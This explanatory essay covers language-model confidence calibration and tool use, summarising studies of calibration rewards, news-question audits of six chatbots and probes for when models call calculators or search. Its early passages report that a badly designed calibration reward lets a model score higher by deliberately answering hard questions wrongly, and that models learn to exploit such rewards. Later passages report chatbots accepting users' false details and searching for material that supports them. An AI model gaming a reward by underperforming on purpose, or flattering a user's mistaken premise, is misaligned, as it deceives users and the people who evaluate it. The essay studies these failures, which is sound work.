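The average score is highest when c equals p. For the sum with a 60% chance, a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average, while 100% earns only 0.20. Software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold, without retraining the model.

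*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is only a calibration penalty, the negative Brier score. An honest attempt at the sum then earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Wu and colleagues' reward avoids this because it is equivalent to the same formula plus one point for a right answer.

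The extra point for a correct answer has to be large enough relative to the calibration penalty. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model scores better by deliberately failing hard questions. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit flawed rewards on practical question sets, and that rewards meeting their conditions were harder to exploit.

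Wu and colleagues tested their trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, against the same model trained only to get answers right. Their model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the other model, and a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.56. Its accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%, so the better confidence estimates did not come with fewer right answers. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71.

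A single confidence figure for a long solution doesn't show which step is doubtful. Wu and colleagues also trained versions that stated a confidence for each step, although the reward depended only on the final answer. They combined these figures either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Taking the lowest was better at identifying wrong steps, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplying and 0.62 before training. It encourages the model to give its lowest confidence to the step most likely to fail.

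Training on maths also improved the model's confidence estimates on factual questions. On SimpleQA, their AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and their calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues regard this as evidence that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. But the model got only about 6% of these questions right, so an error of 0.46 suggests that its average confidence was still around 50%.

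## Calculators, code and web search as ways of knowing

Training a model to respond "I don't know" still leaves the user without an answer. A calculator or search engine can often supply one, and what the model learned in training then matters much less. But the model usually still controls when the tool is used and what input it receives, and it writes the final answer.

### The steps of a tool call

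For a tool call to work, the model has to recognise that it needs help and write a suitable request. After outside software runs the request, the model has to read the result and copy what it needs into its answer.

A model asked for 48263917504682135976 + 31520846375319742608 may fail at once by writing out digits instead of using a tool, because nothing in the question marks it as too hard. If it writes Python instead, it has to copy forty digits into the code, and if it drops one, the code will return the exact answer to a different sum. Running the code is the safest step, though the choice of tool matters. Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly, while a spreadsheet that keeps 15 significant digits would return 79784763880001800000, which is wrong in the last five digits. The model then has to find the total in the code's output and reproduce it token by token.

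Suppose that in February 2026 someone asks how much US tariff revenue reached last year. The model has to work out that "last year" means 2025, recognize that its training data doesn't cover it, and write a search query that brings up the right year. The search engine may not have indexed the best article, or the publisher may block it. The results may contain several figures. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put this question to Gemini 3 Pro. The BBC had reported $240 billion, but Gemini answered $320 billion. One of its sources included excise duties, and another extrapolated a recent pace to a whole year.

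A model can find the right answer and still submit a wrong one. The same researchers asked GPT-5 which department houses India's intelligence service, the Research and Analysis Wing. GPT-5 explained that it was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, but submitted option A.

### Long sums in code

Code removes most errors from long additions. When Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, it stayed close to perfect at every length on the same sums of up to 100 digits that the other models failed. It usually wrote a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's output, but the researchers don't report how many were of each kind.

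Copying the code's output is much easier for a model than carrying digits, but errors still become more likely as the number gets longer. If a model miscopies one digit in 10,000, it will get about 1% of 100-digit answers wrong. A product could avoid this by showing the output to the user directly.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on six tasks, three with a calculator, including multiplication, and three with web search. Each model answered first without the tool, then using it on every question, then choosing when to use it. The researchers capped replies at 512 tokens, which limited written reasoning. The table gives results for three of the models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

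| Task | Model | Right without tool | Right with tool every time | Right when model decides | How often it used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring a number of 4 to 40 digits | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0% | 66% | 35% | 56% |
| Word problems with large numbers | GPT-5.5 | 72% | 75% | 73% | 29% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 64% | 65% | 31% |
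| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 52% | 28% | 51% | 5% |
| Short factual questions, with web search | GPT-5.5 | 65% | 57% | 66% | 49% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 76% | 76% | 100% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% | 69% | 69% | 80% |

GPT-OSS-120B got every square right with a calculator, but almost none without one. Mistral Small missed almost half of that benefit because it didn't call the calculator often enough. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, called it for every square but still got none right, because it so often failed at the other steps.

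Making the models use the calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven on the word problems, where a model has to work out what to calculate. The calculator can't detect that a model has entered the wrong calculation. For example, one problem asks for the total when a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. A model that enters 2287720 ÷ 2 will get the exact result, 1,143,860, but the answer to the problem is 3,431,580.

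A proof checker goes further than a calculator because it tests every step of an argument. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). None of these checks relied on Claude's confidence in its own work. With any theorem, people still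 have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, just as they have to confirm that a calculator was given the right numbers.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

No checker like Lean exists for news, so researchers compare chatbots' answers with published reports. Suzgun and colleagues did this every day from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, one in English for the US and Canada, one in French for Africa, and one each in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the articles. Each question gave the date and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. The four wrong options imitated likely mistakes, such as a nearby number or the wrong speaker.

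Six systems, all released in 2025, answered the resulting 2,100 questions with their developers' own search tools switched on.

| System | Right, all six services | Right, Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for events that the BBC had often reported only hours earlier. But the systems chose each answer from five options, which a person asking about the news doesn't provide. On one day in April the researchers asked the same questions with and without options, and accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 71% without. The ranking of the systems stayed the same.

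The list of options helped GPT-5 answer one news question correctly and hid a confident arithmetic error. The question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 found 357,053 licences and a population of 5,130,251, calculated about 6.05 per 100 people, and chose the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000, which was correct. But those two numbers actually give 6.96 per 100, which is almost exactly halfway between the correct option and another one, 7.7%.

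Without search, the systems still got 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions right, 31 to 46 percentage points less than with it. Guessing would get 20% right, so a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 56%. A model can know that many because the audit's questions come from the day's articles, which also contain old facts. One question was about the average audience of the 1990s television series *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC mentioned after one of its actors died. The audit therefore tests knowledge of older facts as well as new events.

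### Finding the wrong source

All six systems did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for each of the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the error rate of the five strongest systems at about 16% in Hindi and 5 to 8% elsewhere.

The systems write fluent Hindi, so the researchers looked at which sources the systems cited. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. Search also helped less in Hindi, raising GPT-5's score by 15 percentage points, compared with 31 for the US and Canada.

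Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which the systems handle badly in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages.

Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or not enough | 38.8% |
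| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the answer but submitted it in the wrong form | 9.2% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes, both failures to find the right source, account for more than 70% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning. They also note that the model writes the search query and picks which results to trust, so the search engine doesn't cause every failure to find the source. The percentages are approximate, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the answers.

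Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to override its sources. The BBC reported that a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, waited until after 5 pm to learn that his wife had survived a school shooting. Gemini's sources put the school's lockdown at 1:20 pm and people's departure "more than two hours" later, and from these times it inferred that he must have heard at about 3:30.

Some answers marked wrong were debatable. The BBC gave the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* as about six million. Grok 4 looked up the figures for each season, calculated a weighted average of 4.95 million and chose five million, which may well be closer to the truth.

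### Searching for support for a mistake

People also get details wrong when they ask about the news. To test this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of questions about the US and Canada. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC's figure of 53% came from a different organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform. The questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

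| System | Right on ordinary questions, all services | Right on questions with a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored little better than the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers think that models often accept the user's version of events and then search for material that fits it. A search can then make a wrong answer worse by adding real links to a false claim.

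The scores probably overstate the harm for some systems. Abstaining counts as correct, but a model that pointed out the wrong organisation and then chose 53% would lose the point, though it would have told the user everything they needed. That may be part of the reason why Claude noticed 78% of the false details but got only 46% of the questions right. The scoring rule can't explain any wrong answers GPT-5 gave on the 64% of questions where it noticed nothing. The test was also small, with 100 questions per system over four days, and the researchers wrote the mistakes to be subtle.

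### Why a chatbot with a search tool may not search

The systems in the audit had search switched on, and the questions gave the date. Everyday products are less predictable. In January 2026, CJR published the Tow Center's inquiry into why ChatGPT had denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro and then reported it correctly two days later. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The Tow Center concluded that the real problem was that ChatGPT had not triggered a search the first time, rather than its training cutoff.

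Live search uses computing power and makes the user wait, so companies don't run it for every question. Routing software selects search or other tools based on the question's wording and context. If it predicts that the training data is enough, the model answers from what it learned in training. Companies don't disclose how their routing works, and it probably changes often.

The Tow Center repeated only one question, so OpenAI may have fixed only that one, as Marcus supposed, but the complaint doesn't depend on the cause. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT decides whether to search based on what the user asks, and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. CJR argues that users should regard it as a defect when such a product doesn't search the web after being asked a plain question about current events.

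A company's written instructions to its model may also affect when the model searches. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two sets of instructions that developers have published. xAI tells Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff date and tells it to warn users about possible later developments and suggest turning on web search. So in that version of the Claude app, whether Claude could search depended partly on the user's settings. The researchers don't claim that these instructions explain the differences in accuracy.

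How a question reaches a model also matters. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. It used application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send questions to a model without going through the consumer app, because it can't tell which version of a model a person gets in an app. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

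Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI. When Google put the same claims to the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also objected that the API is not the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the images.

Google's point about the two channels is fair, since the app may use a newer model, different instructions and more searching. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could find articles debunking the claims. The retest can't show what the website would have answered on the day a rumour started. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation, also made several of the errors. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be used to calculate an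 error rate for either channel.

Suzgun and colleagues describe their six systems as production versions, but they too sent their questions through APIs. The 85% they report for GPT-5 may therefore be higher or lower than what a ChatGPT user would have got that month.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Tools may not solve the problem of confident errors, even if code gets long sums right and search finds most news. The main reason for doubt is that a model which chooses when to use a tool must first recognise that it needs one. This takes the same self-knowledge that often fails when the model has to decide whether to say "I don't know".

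A model's overall accuracy depends on which sums it uses code for, even when the code is equally reliable. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50-digit sums right unaided and 99.9% right with code, and uses code nine times out of ten. Its overall accuracy is 99.9% if it skips the code only for sums it would have got right anyway, 95.9% if it skips at random, and 89.9% if it skips only where it is confident and wrong.

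Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this choice in four small open models. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools. If a model failed at least once, they counted it as needing a tool for that question. Then they offered it a calculator or a search engine. Their counts give the following rates of use:

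| Model | Calculator, when needed | Calculator, when not needed | Search, when needed | Search, when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Three of the models used the calculator for fewer than a third of the problems where they needed it. Llama 3.2 3B used it more often for problems it could reliably solve than for those it couldn't.

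The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations. The probes could often predict whether a model needed a tool, especially for arithmetic, even when the model didn't call one. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong a word, because they trained the probes on the models' actual results, so a good probe's predictions will differ from the model's behaviour wherever that behaviour is wrong. In arithmetic, a probe may also succeed just by detecting long numbers and multiplication signs, which make a problem hard for any small model.

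The signal is still useful. When software used the probe's output to force or block tool calls on new problems, the share of wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B. On factual questions it fell less, from 30% to 20% for Qwen and from 29% to 16% for Llama.

Larger models are better at choosing when to use a tool, at least for calculations that look hard. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used the calculator for all the long squares. It was less selective with search, which it used for 49% of the short factual questions, though searching improved its answer on only 11%.

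### Using a fixed rule instead

A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment of what it knows by setting a fixed rule, such as "always compute long sums in code, and always search for current events." This rule depends only on the question, and it is easy to check how long a number is or whether a date falls after the training cutoff.

For arithmetic, the rule has little downside. A calculator is fast and free, and its result is right whether or not the model needed it. On the squares, all seven models did at least as well when they used it every time as when they chose whether to use it.

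The case for always searching is weaker. GPT-5.5's score on the short factual questions fell from 65% to 57% when it had to search every time. Since searching corrected 11% of its answers, it must have turned about 19% from right to wrong. Some of those answers may have been marked wrong because the answer key was out of date. For example, one question asks for the richest billionaire in China, and a live search may find a newer answer than the one in the key. But search results can also mislead a model that already had a good answer. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue" without search, it described the colour, and every claim in its answer was correct. With search, it found Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and only 58% of its claims were correct. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a similar loss when a model used tools on problems it could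 solve more than 90% of the time without them.

A probe could in principle limit searching to the questions that need it. For descriptions of people and things like Sky Blue, Wu and colleagues matched the 76% that GPT-OSS-120B scored when it always searched, while searching for only 72% of the questions. But on questions from real users, the same method lowered the model's score from 57% to 50%, because searching often made its answers worse. Deciding when to search requires predicting both whether the model lacks the answer and whether searching will help. The researchers found the second much harder to predict, since it depends on what the search engine returns.

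The model also has to recognise which questions a rule covers. One real user in the study asked "how does walmart 401k match work". The question contains no date and doesn't look like news, but a company can change its pension contributions at any time. The need for a calculation can be just as hard to spot. A rule that sends long sums to a calculator wouldn't have applied to GPT-5's faulty division in the question about gun licences, because that question didn't look like a sum. The rule would have to cover every calculation the model makes while answering, not just those the user asks for.

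Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix long addition. They object to the wider strategy of repairing each weakness as somebody discovers it, because this leaves models with weaknesses that nobody has yet anticipated. But a specific fix is enough for a known failure such as adding 50-digit numbers, and a developer doesn't have to wait for a general solution.

### When the sources are silent or wrong

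Search gives a model access to what people have published, but at first there may be nothing about a new claim. In Full Fact's test, reporters asked about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. When Full Fact asked again after its article appeared, all three gave the right answer. As far as we know, the models hadn't changed, but the article was now available for them to find.

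An empty search result is weak evidence that a very recent event did not happen, because reporters need time to publish. Search does repair one flaw in the "I would have heard about it by now" argument, since it lets the model find recent reports. Finding none hardly counts against an explosion said to have happened ten minutes ago, but it counts heavily against a large explosion said to have happened in a capital city two days ago.

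False reports are harder to deal with than missing ones because the search appears to have worked. If five websites repeat one mistaken story, a model that treats them as five independent sources will become more confident without good reason. Corrections don't always solve this. Two Gemini models kept identifying a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real after Full Fact had debunked it. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but in the same test began answering that he wasn't the mayor.

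Casualty figures and other details can also differ between reports and change as more becomes known. In the February audit, GPT-5 answered that five children were among the nine people killed in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and cited *People*. The BBC reported six children. GPT-5 wrote that five "were confirmed", with no date and no mention of other counts. If it had given the report's date and attributed the figure to *People*, the reader would at least have known that the number might be out of date.
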